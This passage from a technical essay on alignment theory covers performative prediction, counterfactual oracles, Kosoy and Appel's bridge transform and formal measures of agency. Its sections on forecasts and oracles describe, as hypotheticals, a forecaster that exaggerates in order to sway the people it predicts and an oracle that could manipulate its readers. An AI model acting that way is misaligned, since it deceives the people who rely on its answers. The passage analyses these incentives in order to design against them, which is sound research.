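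Whenever the program picks machine 3, it treats the choice as an expert's, which would be six times as likely if machine 3 were the best. If the machine then fails to pay, the odds fall to a third of that. Together, the pick and the loss double the odds in favour of machine 3 over any other machine, so the program becomes more confident that machine 3 is the best even as it loses. When the program treated its choices as interventions, only the payouts affected the odds, and it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs.

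Ortega proves that an agent can safely act on what it learns from watching others, in the limited sense that it will imitate them well, if a coin toss decides at each point whether it sees the next action or has to supply it. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which it will be. Suppose the behaviour to imitate is deterministic, the coin is fair and the true program has a prior weight of 2^-100. An agent that uses the whole universal mixture will then make an expected total of at most about 69 mistakes, however long it runs. If the coin is biased so that the agent has to supply nine actions out of ten on average, the limit rises to about 624.

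A two-stage design breaks the condition about the coin. The learner observes every action in the first stage and its successor produces every action in the second, so the change is easy to detect. Ortega lists this as one way the transfer can fail. The theorem concerns imitation rather than planning, and Ortega says it does not guarantee safety.

### Reports that change the data

Hibbard's proposition that π6 takes no unintended action covers only a single report. If people use the report and the designers later relearn the model, the new history will contain the report's effects. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a language model generates a lot of text, the text enters the data, and relearning confirms the model's biases. Labelling the text as the model's own output would stop it from counting as evidence, but the data would still contain the reactions of people who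 read it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that influence what they forecast. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest expected error on the data that arise when people use model θ_t.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a toy economy in which companies' profits depend partly on published forecasts. A company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × f when someone publishes the forecast f. A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. Retraining changes the forecast to 7.8, which leads to a profit of 8.88, and so on until the forecast and the profit are both 10.5. The forecaster is then exactly right, but its recent data contain no sign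 that the company would have earned 6 without a forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches one quickly if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't change too much in response to the model. If each unit of forecast added more than one unit of profit, for example, the company's forecasts would grow without limit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes no assumptions about how people react, but requires that the learner be allowed to randomise among models. It shows that any learner that eventually does as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight settles into such an equilibrium.

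Once a forecaster is stable, its errors are fixed, but it still influences the outcomes it predicts. Ordinary accuracy checks won't reveal that influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that actively shape the data even though no efficient test can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes.

A version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example shows how much a forecaster scored on its published forecasts can gain by influencing people. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group would vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast f changes the share to 0.7 + 0.2 × (f − 0.5). The stable forecast is 75 per cent, which comes true exactly and has an expected squared error of 0.1875 for each person. A forecast of 83 per cent would raise turnout to only 77 per cent, but the expected error would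 fall to about 0.183, because people become easier to predict as the group becomes more uniform. The best-scoring forecaster therefore exaggerates. A planner scored on results would look for this advantage, but retraining by the rule above would not find it, because it treats the data as fixed in each round.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, has nothing to gain by manipulating the people who read its answers. In a small random share of cases, which they call erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome F and scores the answer x by a rule such as −(F − x)², which rewards honest estimates. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads its answer. The answer affects the reward only when nobody reads it, so the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F in a world where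 nobody reads it.

In their experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 such companies and learned only from erasures. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero. For the company above, it would forecast a profit of 6, but publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. The forecast is accurate only for a world in which nobody reads it. That can be what readers need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people ask about future risks in order to prevent them, so a good warning should fail to come true.

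The erasures also provide information that retraining alone can't. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework omits the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one. For the company, that effect is the difference between 6 and 7.8, and a forecaster needs some unpublished forecasts to measure it.

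The method works only if the automatic system can check the answer and resist manipulation. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle also needs 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model the oracle uses to plan, so no real answers are withheld. This removes the same incentive, but the model must already be right about what would happen if nobody read the answer.

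Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal limits the oracle to a short list of answers its designers believe are safe. The oracle could still choose a self-fulfilling answer, and a choice from a short list conveys too few bits to describe an entire environment model. Erasure also suits Hibbard's first stage badly. A forecaster can withhold its forecast for one company and publish the others, but once a second-stage agent acts on a model of the whole of society, no part of that society remains unaffected for comparison.

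## Finding which computations an environment model contains

If the first stage produces an accurate environment model, the designers have a program made of variables and update rules, and they have to find the people in it. Hibbard's search by name, address and photographs may lead to the part of the model that predicts how a person looks, but the second stage needs the part that predicts what that person would say and the preferences that underlie it.

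### Programs without labels

Even Hibbard's world of three on-off variables has more than one accurate description. The true rules use s, r and v. Define x = s xor r and write the model with x, r and v instead. Leaving out the random flips, the rules become

x_t = x_{t−1} xor v_{t−1}

r_t = x_{t−1} xor r_{t−1}

v_t = r_{t−1}

This version makes exactly the same predictions, but no variable in it holds s. Anyone looking for s has to know that s equals x xor r.

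In a model of society, one person might be spread over millions of variables, each of which might also help to predict other people. Another model that fits the history equally well could encode the same person differently, so a decoder built for the first model would be useless for the second. This affects both an agent that keeps many models and Hibbard's agent whenever it relearns its model.

The model may not contain her preferences at all. If the history contains only typed conversations, a short program might predict her sentences from general patterns in language. It would give "I'd like some tea" a high probability without containing anything that corresponds to liking tea.

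Knowing in advance which program to look for wouldn't guarantee finding it in the model. A text search can find a literal copy, but the model might contain a different program that does the same thing, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same outputs.

John Conway's Game of Life illustrates the difficulty. It runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. It has 16 forms, one for each combination of its four phases and four directions of travel, so a simple program can find every glider on a grid by comparing each small block of cells with those forms.

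Now suppose the model stores a grid of 10 by 10 cells in an unknown order. There are about 10^158 possible orders, and in most of them the 16 pictures match nothing. An analyst could still undo the shuffle, because each cell's next state depends on only nine cells, and these dependencies show which cells are neighbours. But the model could also store combinations of many cells, as x combines s and r, or encrypt the whole grid. The gliders would then be very hard to find, even though a glider, unlike a person, has an exact definition.

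### When almost anything can run almost any program

If a model counts as containing Conway's Game of Life whenever some decoder (a mapping from the model's states to Life grids) produces a correct run, then nearly everything counts, because any mapping is allowed. For example, a stone warming in the sun goes through a long series of slightly different states. A decoder could map the first state to the first grid of a Life run, the second state to the second grid, and so on, so the stone would count as containing Life.

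Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* discusses what a genuine computer has that a rock lacks, and Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* covers the "triviality results" and ways to avoid them. According to *Introduction to this Volume*, Paul Schweizer denies that there are objective facts about which physical systems compute. The introduction replies that treating a brain as a computer can still be worthwhile because it helps to explain and predict what the brain does, while treating a pile of sand as a computer doesn't help in this way. That is enough to defend computational psychology, but a machine looking for the people it should serve needs a rule it can apply to identify them.

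The usual rule penalizes complex mappings. As a table, the stone's mapping takes 100,000 bits for 1,000 steps of a 100-cell grid. A decoder for a computer that really runs Life only has to specify where the grid is in memory and how the computer stores it, so its length doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

Penalizing only the decoder's length doesn't rule out the stone. A much shorter decoder, of perhaps a few hundred bits, can use the stone's temperature as a clock, read off the step number t and do all the computing itself by calculating the t-th grid from Conway's rules. One remedy is to penalize the decoder's running time too. Another is to require, as causal accounts of computation do, that the system's states cause one another in the way the program's steps do. Miłkowski's *Beyond Formal Structure* examines these accounts and tries to improve them. Flipping a cell in the computer's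 memory changes the later grids as Conway's rules require, but no change to the stone has that effect.

Choosing how heavily to penalize long decoders is also a problem. A person is a complicated arrangement of matter, so even a correct decoder for her would be long, and a limit strict enough to exclude every stone might also exclude her.

Kosoy and Appel have a separate objection to putting such mappings into hypotheses. If a hypothesis already maps its physics to paperclips, it takes very few extra bits to add a law that doubles the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) when all paperclips are red. An agent that favours short hypotheses would take this law seriously, though no physicist would.

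### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism identifies computations without a decoder, by testing whether the universe would have looked different if a program's output had been different.

A table can list an output for every program, even programs that never halt. Giving those programs an output does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about it. A hypothesis is a joint belief about which table is correct and what state the physical universe is in. Hypotheses may describe the universe in different terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields, but they all use the same tables.

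For the comparison to work, the agent must treat a program's output as unknown. Infra-Bayesianism allows this by replacing a single probability distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. If the agent knows nothing about a yes-or-no output, the set includes every distribution from a certain "yes" to a certain "no". To find out what a hypothesis implies if the output is "yes", the agent keeps only the distributions that assign zero probability to "no".

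The AKS primality test is a program that decides whether a number is prime. Suppose a hypothesis describes a room where an unrealistically fast computer runs the test on 2^82,589,933 − 1, then lights a green lamp if the output is "prime" or a red lamp if it is "composite". No universe is consistent with both outputs, so this universe is certainly running the test. If the computer is unplugged, both lamps stay dark whatever the test would output, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think the test is running.

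In between, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody plugged the computer in. The two outputs then give these probabilities:

if "prime": green 0.7, dark 0.3

if "composite": red 0.7, dark 0.3

The distributions overlap by 0.3, the probability of the dark room they share. Kosoy and Appel prove that the chance that the program isn't running is at most this overlap, so here the test is running with probability at least 0.7.

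A single probability distribution can't show which computations an environment model contains. In reply to readers of Kosoy and Appel, Kosoy explained that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses the result is, more or less, that all programs are always running. In her informal example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. An agent whose hypothesis already includes the fact that 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime will also count that fact as present in the universe, whether or not the lamp is there. The result therefore seems to describe the agent's knowledge. Kosoy and Appel partly answer this by arguing that the agent is itself part of the universe, so once it has learned the fact, the universe does contain it. They leave open whether two agents would always agree.

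The bridge transform extends the comparison to all programs at once. For each state of the universe, it gives a set of tables that are physically indistinguishable, and a program is running if every table in the set gives it the same output. Suppose there are only two programs, P and Q, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Each table lists P's output and then Q's, so the possible tables are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If a lit lamp shows that P outputs 1, the set is {10, 11}. Both tables give P the same output, so P is running, but they give Q different outputs. If the lit lamp instead shows that P xor Q is 1, the set is {01, 10}. The universe then contains a fact about the pair without settling either output, and a list of running programs would omit that fact. The definition requires, roughly, that swapping any table for another in the same set gives something the original hypothesis still allows.

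### Gliders and people without a decoder

To look for gliders, the agent can consider the program that applies Conway's rules to a patch of cells and returns the state of one cell some steps later. If the program had returned "dead" instead of "live", the grid would contain different bits, whether or not it was encrypted. So the universe is running the program, and the agent can establish this without the decryption key. The stone would have warmed up in the same way whatever the program returned, so it isn't running the program. A contrived hypothesis could still make the stone's temperature depend on Conway's rules, but it would be longer, so the agent would give it less weight.

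Kosoy and Appel use this to define an agent that maximises gliders in Conway's Game of Life. The agent treats a patch of the game's history as real if the universe is running the computations for that patch and for everything in its past. It takes its score from the best history that qualifies.

The program for a person takes everything she has perceived and done so far and returns her next action. If it had returned "coffee" instead of "tea" when a waiter came to her table, she would have a different drink in front of her, so the universe is running that program on that input. Many programs would return the same actions, and PreDCA chooses between them by scoring them as agents.

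The AI finds itself the same way, using its own source code. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives the example of an agent predicting whether it will see a red room. The agent compares what would happen if its program responded to a red room by raising its left hand with what would happen if it raised its right. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the universe would differ between the two cases. An agent like AIXI would need extra rules to connect the laws of physics to its own camera, and these rules may be longer than the laws themselves.

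The encoding problem remains because the agent still has to learn which physical events depend on which outputs. Filan asked how much of this somebody has to specify by hand. Kosoy replied that the prior allows any connection, or none, and the evidence narrows the possibilities. She and Appel have not proved how quickly that would happen or worked out how much computation the bridge transform needs.

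Designers could not simply apply the transform to Hibbard's λ(h) either, because λ(h) predicts observations from actions and has no table of outputs to vary. To learn what would follow if the woman's answer were different, they would have to find the lines of λ(h) that model her and edit them.

### Knowing an output without running the program

Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, objects that the test also counts programs that aren't running. Consider a formal system, a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. One program searches for a model, a structure in which all the axioms hold, which would show that the system is consistent. Another searches for a contradiction, which would show that it is inconsistent. If the first program succeeds, the second never will, and the AI has to know basic mathematical facts like this to model the world well. Suppose the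 universe runs only the first program, and it finds a model. If the second program would have found a contradiction, the first would have found no model, and the universe would have looked different. So the test counts both programs as running. Soto writes that it detects "which computations' outputs the universe has information about", and reports that Kosoy has said the same.

Soto notes that the same thing happens with programs that always halt, such as the AKS primality test. By Kosoy and Appel's criterion, the universe has run AKS on the prime 2^82,589,933 − 1. AKS would need more than 10^40 steps to check that number, so no computer on Earth has ever run it on that input. The computer that discovered the prime in 2018 used the much faster Lucas–Lehmer test. But the two tests must agree, so if AKS had returned "composite", the discovery would not have been announced.

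This is harmless for prime numbers but could do harm when the program is a person. Suppose an AI wants the universe to run a certain woman's program on pleasant inputs, such as a warm bath. If it can deduce how she would react without simulating her in any detail, the universe will have information about the program's output, and the AI may get full credit for the bath even though she never experienced it. Similarly, a model that only predicts what she says might be counted as containing her when it does not.

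Soto doubts that a small repair will work, because the behaviour follows so naturally from the framework. One of Kosoy and Appel's theorems supports him. It shows that if a program's output is a fixed function of other programs' outputs, leaving that program out, applying the transform and then calculating its output gives the same result as including it from the start. The transform therefore cannot distinguish a program that physically runs from one whose output merely follows from those of programs that do.

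### What an agent can value in this framework

Each hypothesis has its own physics, so an agent's values refer to which computations are running and what they output, rather than directly to physical states. Kosoy restated the case for this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she also renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation". Like Hibbard's model-based utility functions, such values can cover things the agent never observes. They also make it easier to compare agents with different senses, which have no observations in common, because a human and an AI can both have preferences about the same computations. The drawback is that a simulation of a person counts as much as the person, since the agent cares which program is running and not what is running it.

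The agent's values have to follow what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes things worse. This is because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the unplugged room, a more detailed description might reveal a second computer under the floor that is running AKS, and any description could be refined further. The agent judges its policies by the worst case, so if it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program is running somewhere unseen, and nothing the agent did could change that.

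Kosoy's example is a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Write V for the value of the experiences the universe gives it. The principle requires

V(neither) ≤ V(red) ≤ V(both)

V(neither) ≤ V(green) ≤ V(both).

It doesn't show whether red or green is better. If the two rooms are replaced with a contented life and a life of agony, the agent can value the first at 1 and the second at 0. It will choose contentment over agony if it can have only one, but it will give up nothing to prevent the agony, because it can't value agony below 0. For such an agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything, though most people can imagine worse outcomes.

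Kosoy and Appel offer several responses. They find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension to describe them. The formalism might also be wrong, but the obvious patch, which keeps only the extreme cases of the transform, stops it from working properly when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. People who prefer death to suffering might be expressing a belief that death isn't really the end. Another option is to accept the principle and its odd results.

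They also argue that the practical damage may be small. An AI that followed the principle while serving someone who valued gliders would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, and a great deal must already have gone wrong for it to face that choice. They add an exception that is easier to imagine, in which an AI serving several users creates a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. The AI would count Bob's loss as zero. People also commonly want to prevent suffering, and an AI that could only pursue this aim by promoting something else would sometimes make bad tradeoffs.

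A year after publication, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems and had worked mostly on regret bounds, which are limits on how much an agent loses while learning. She has since posted more results on regret bounds, including a paper with Appel as first author.

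The framework also can't count copies. It determines only whether a program is running on a given input, so eighty computers running it on the same input count the same as one. Kosoy defends this with a series of cases. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of an AI. She then imagines moving them side by side, merging them into one machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, and replacing that machine with one that has thicker wires. She sees no point in the series at which two copies clearly become one, and concludes that the number of copies is not well defined. People with different experiences still count separately because their programs receive different inputs, so the limitation affects only exact duplicates.

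Soto grants that she may be right about this but thinks it could still cause trouble. The AI is supposed to infer a real person's utility function, and that person may believe that ten identical simulations of suffering are ten times as bad as one. The person's choices will reflect that belief, but the AI has to explain them with a function that counts the ten simulations as one and can't value any of them below zero.

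## Deciding which computations are agents

The bridge transform gives the AI a very long list of running programs. If a woman orders tea in a café, the list includes programs for her, the waiter, the thermostat and the card reader. To find the woman, the AI needs a rule that separates agents from everything else.

Most formal rules for identifying agents build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits, but it's usually easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It needs some restriction, because any object's behavior fits some goal. A table, for example, could be described as successfully pursuing the goal of staying where it is.

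### Kosoy's agency score

Kosoy's score measures how hard it would be to match a program's success by luck. Take a program G and a utility function U, draw another policy π at random from a baseline distribution ξ, and find the chance that π does at least as well as G:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)], with π drawn from ξ.

U(π) is the expected utility if π chose the program's actions, averaged over the possible universes. A good plan that fails through bad luck therefore still scores well.

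Suppose a cleaning robot makes ten left-or-right turns and arrives at its charger, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences leads there. If the baseline picks each turn by coin toss, 1 policy in 1,024 does as well as the robot, and g is 10 bits. If U gave every outcome the same utility, every policy would do as well as the robot and g would be 0.

Kosoy and Appel define g for a goal that is already given. PreDCA has to search for the goal, so it measures agency by g − K(U), where K(U) is the description length of the utility function. If "reach the charger" takes 6 bits to write down, the robot's net score is 4 bits.

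The subtraction corrects for choosing the goal after seeing the behaviour. There are at most 64 goals of 6 bits. A robot that tosses coins has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits on any given one, so its chance of scoring 10 bits on at least one of them is at most 1 in 16, or 2^-4. The same argument covers goals of every length, provided they are written in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The chance that a policy drawn from the baseline gets a net score of t bits or more on any goal is then at most 2^-t, which is about one in a million for a net score of 20 bits.

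### Goals that copy the behaviour

A high score shows that the behaviour is unlikely to have come from the baseline, which isn't much evidence of agency if the baseline is coin tossing. Suppose the robot's steering jams and it turns left 1,000 times in a row. The goal "always turn left" might take 8 bits to describe, and only one of the 2^1000 possible sequences achieves it, so the jammed robot has a net score of 992 bits.

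A related problem arises with a working robot. Suppose its program is 300 bits long, and one random sequence of 1,000 turns in every 2^30 reaches the charger. The goal of reaching the charger then has a net score of 30 − 6 = 24 bits. The goal "do exactly what this robot does" takes slightly more than 300 bits to write, but only one sequence in 2^1000 achieves it, so its net score is nearly 700 bits. Similarly, once a person's recorded actions took more bits than a description of her brain, the highest-scoring goal would be to act exactly like that brain. An AI that adopted this goal could not use any knowledge she lacks, because it could only copy her.

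The objection depends on the baseline, ξ. Kosoy and Appel's definition allows any ξ, but they recommend a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's, which blocks the copying goal. A random draw from this prior produces the robot's own 300-bit program with a probability of at least 2^-300, and that program does as well as the robot by any standard, so g can't exceed 300 bits for any goal. The copying goal also takes about 300 bits to describe, because anyone who had it could reconstruct the robot's behaviour by choosing, at each turn, the action that keeps the utility at its maximum. The net score is therefore about zero. The jammed robot scores no higher, since an 8-bit program that always turns left limits its g to 8 bits.

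Reaching the charger remains a 6-bit goal. If the shortest program that gets there is 40 bits long, g is at most 40 bits and the net score is at most 34. In general, with K(G) as the length of the shortest program that behaves like G,

g(G|U) − K(U) ≤ K(G) − K(U),

so a system can score well only if its program is much longer than the description of its goal.

These bounds hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Changing the language can shift them by up to the length of a translator between the two languages, which may be hundreds of bits. The cleaning robot's 4 bits are too few to show anything, and only large scores count as evidence. No general procedure can compute K exactly, so users of the score would have to estimate it.

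### Exhaustive search and the cost of computing

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposed a later version called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It uses the length of a program instead of a probability:

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U, M)].

Here π′ is the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, and M is a universal Turing machine. Each choice of M defines a different universal prior, which represents the agent's beliefs, so the measure can be used to identify agents with mistaken beliefs. For example, a man who carries an umbrella across a desert every day is bad at staying dry with as little effort as possible, unless he expects rain. If we attribute that belief to him, K(U, M) includes the complexity of the strange belief as well as the goal.

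ADAM can't exceed the length of the shortest program for π, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading it as roughly the number of bits in that program that contribute to agency. AIXI, which no program can implement, has an infinite score. A table of a million random actions takes about a million bits to describe, but presumably few of those bits serve any goal. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that filling in a table at random produces, on average, no more agency than the short program that does the filling.

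A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that some very capable agents would score low because explicit planning takes so little code. Suppose, for example, that the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 2,000 bits, and that a routine for searching every line of play takes another 300. The resulting 2,300-bit program plays perfectly given enough time, but its score for the goal of winning is at most 2,300 − 2,000 = 300 bits. The same limit applies to a grandmaster, or to an engine with billions of learned parameters, because the exhaustive search does at least as well as either.

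In an unknown environment, no program can plan perfectly against the universal prior. But the reader pointed out that a planner can get closer by searching for longer, and that an instruction to search for an extremely large number of steps takes few bits to write. Kosoy replied that she knew about the problem and expected this form of ADAM to be only a toy model. A more realistic model would account for computing resources. If each doubling of the running time counted as one extra bit, for example, searching the roughly 10^120 possible games of chess would add about 400 bits. The limit for chess players would rise from 300 bits to about 700, and an engine that played well in a few seconds could get credit for avoiding that search.

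### Comparing two explanations

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies Bayes' theorem to Dennett's idea. The paper describes a "device" by the output it gives for each input and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then calculates the probability that a system is one or the other from its behaviour alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the work closest to its own. It explains that the method puts a Solomonoff prior on utility functions and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but occasionally takes a random one.

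The cleaning robot can illustrate the calculation. Suppose it now chooses among four directions at each step and takes the best one 20 times in a row. Under the agent explanation, the goal has a prior weight of 2^-6. If the robot picks a direction at random a tenth of the time, it takes the best one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × ¼ = 0.925. Under the device explanation, a 12-bit rule reproduces the whole route. With equal prior odds between agents and devices, the weights are

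agent: 2^-6 × 0.925^20 ≈ 0.0033

device: 2^-12 ≈ 0.00024,

so the robot is an agent with a probability of about 93 per cent. If somebody then moves the charger and the robot takes 20 good steps towards the new position, the agent explanation keeps its 6-bit goal, while the device explanation needs another 12-bit rule. The odds rise from about 13 to 1 to more than 11,000 to 1.

A goal that just copies behavior, such as "do what this stone does", takes at least as many bits to describe as the corresponding device, so it never makes the stone look more like an agent than a device. The result depends on which devices are allowed. If a device can be any program, it might contain a planner and a goal, and the agent explanation would then be shorter only by the length of the planner. Orseau, McGill and Legg illustrated their method with the paths of an object in a small grid world, which is far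 simpler than any model that contains people.

MacDermott and colleagues ask how far a system pursues a goal instead of whether it is an agent. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming that it has the goal. For each level of success at the goal, take the most random policy that achieves it. Use the policy from this set that best predicts the system, and compare it with guessing uniformly among the available actions. The score is the expected total, over all the system's decisions, of

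log₂ m(a) − log₂(1/n),

where m(a) is the probability that the predicting policy gives to the action taken, and n is the number of actions available.

Take a mouse that can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, with each equally likely. If it always runs to the cheese, the goal predicts its choice with certainty and it scores 1 bit. If it runs to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the score is

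0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict its behaviour.

The measure applies to causal models and to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. It can test a single known utility function or search a whole class of them. When it searches a class, the choice of class has to serve the same purpose as K(U) in Kosoy's formula. If the class contains every possible function, it includes one that rewards always going left, and any system that behaves deterministically can get the maximum score.

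Other researchers look for beliefs as well as goals. In *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) map a system's internal states to beliefs about a hidden part of the world. As the system receives inputs, those beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the system's actions must be the best ones given its beliefs and its goal. An agent is a system together with an interpretation of this kind, so the same machine can be several agents or none.

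This test uses the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, but it is still very permissive. In *Formalising the Intentional Stance* (2024), Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and a co-author known as timorl prove, in a related framework, that every system can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals, though the interpretation may be trivial. For example, a stone's behaviour is optimal if we interpret the stone as indifferent to everything. They also show that such a description can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic, and deterministic systems include many things nobody would call agents. Identifying people in an environment model therefore takes some further requirement, such as simplicity.

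### Changing what the actions do

All these tests measure how well a goal fits what a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

If the floor is so slippery that 90 per cent of the time the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for, it is more likely to get the cheese by heading away from it. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the floor will head away from it, while a clockwork mouse that steers towards the smell of cheese will usually miss it.

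In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism, a rule for how it depends on other variables. The mouse's policy is the mechanism behind its choice of direction, and the floor's slipperiness is part of the mechanism that determines where the mouse ends up. The experimenter changes the slipperiness and checks whether the policy changes in response. Kenton and colleagues use such dependencies between mechanisms in an algorithm that can discover from data which variables are an agent's decisions and which represent its utility.

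This test rules out a copying goal without measuring the goal's length. The jammed robot will keep turning left whatever effect its turns have, so nothing suggests it turns left for a purpose. But an analyst has to change how the world works and give the system a chance to learn about the change. Someone who has not yet learned that the floor is slippery will fail the test, as will someone acting out of habit.

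A two-stage design could run these experiments inside the environment model, so real people wouldn't be exposed to slippery floors. The model would have to correctly predict how people would respond to changes that nobody has tried, and the analyst would have to find the part of the program that represents the floor. If the model simulates people in detail, the experiments might also harm the simulated people.

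### Five cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. A program for the thermostat needs the number 20 and a comparison, and so does the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. The thermostat's net score under Kosoy's formula is therefore close to zero, so applying Bayes' theorem barely changes the odds that it is an agent rather than a device.

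MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a very different result, because the goal predicts every decision the thermostat makes. A thermostat that decides between on and off once a minute can score up to 1 bit a minute. A chess program choosing among about 30 legal moves can score up to log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits a move, or about 196 bits in a 40-move game. The thermostat can match that in under three and a half hours. The measure works as its designers intended, since the thermostat's behaviour does fit its goal, but an AI that chose whom to serve by the highest total would be badly misled.

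Whether a system counts as an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents* depends on what the system includes. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, a thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. But if the system includes the engineers who design the thermostat, it counts as an agent, because they would have wired the thermostat the other way round for a cooler.

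The chess program raises the question of whether it matters how a system produces its behaviour. Two programs could make the same move in every position even though one searches ahead and the other looks up its moves in a huge table that the first one filled in. A score based only on the policy, such as ADAM, must rate them equally. But if the rules changed so that the checkmated player wins, and both programs were given the new rules, the searching program would play differently and the table would not, so only the first passes Kenton and colleagues' test. A neural network that learned chess by playing millions of games falls between the two. It would have learned different moves if the rules had changed before training, but once its parameters are fixed, it may keep playing to win under the old rules.

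Evolution also adapts when its "actions" start to have different effects. If snow stopped falling, white fur would no longer hide hares in winter. Brown hares would leave more offspring, and after many generations most hares would stay brown all year. No hare chooses its colour, but the population still adapts, so evolution passes the causal test if the analyst waits long enough.

Evolution looks less like an agent when compared with a planner. In vertebrate eyes, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave the eye through a gap in them, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes don't have this arrangement. A planner aiming for good eyesight could redesign the eye, but evolution can only build on small changes that survive at each step. The goal of leaving many descendants therefore predicts the broad direction of evolution better than its details, and a mechanical description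 in terms of mutation and selection may predict both better. The mechanical description is also short, which limits evolution's score under a simplicity prior. Evolution would have an enormous score if the baseline were coin tosses, since random assembly almost never produces an eye.

A company is a harder case because it contains agents. A drinks company that switches to glass bottles when a government taxes plastic passes the causal test, and so does the purchasing manager who orders the glass. The company can build things that no employee could build alone, so it might score higher than any of its employees under a version of Kosoy's score that accounts for computing resources. An AI looking for a person could then find her employer instead, and the company's profits are a poor guide to what she wants.

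Kosoy hopes that combining the bridge transform with an agency measure will show where each agent begins and ends. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists several possible boundaries for a single human. The person's inputs might be the light that reaches the retinas and the outputs muscle contractions, or both might be electrical signals at the surface of the brain or of the cortex. The person's inner monologue might also count as input and output. Each boundary defines a different program, and Kosoy proposes using the measure to determine which of these programs are agents. She says she doesn't know how this would work for humans in practice, and suggests combining the theory with brain science once the theory is more mature.

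The AI should be able to serve the sleeping person, but she does almost nothing for eight hours. "Lies still and breathes" describes that behaviour briefly and accurately, so Orseau, McGill and Legg's method would classify her as a device unless its data included her waking behaviour. She also fails the causal test if the change happens after she falls asleep. For example, if turning over in bed started to unlock the front door, she would keep turning over.

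Kosoy's score can do better because it applies to a whole policy, including what the woman would do if the smoke alarm went off. The AI still has to work out that policy. At three in the morning, the universe runs her program on little except darkness and silence, and many programs would give the same outputs for those inputs. The AI has to use her daytime behaviour, or what it knows about brains, to tell her apart from something that would lie still through the alarm. If it ranked systems by MacDermott and colleagues' measure for that night alone, using her daytime goals, she would score close to zero, while the thermostat in her bedroom could score up to 480 bits.

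## Choosing which humans to serve: lists, channels and causal precedence

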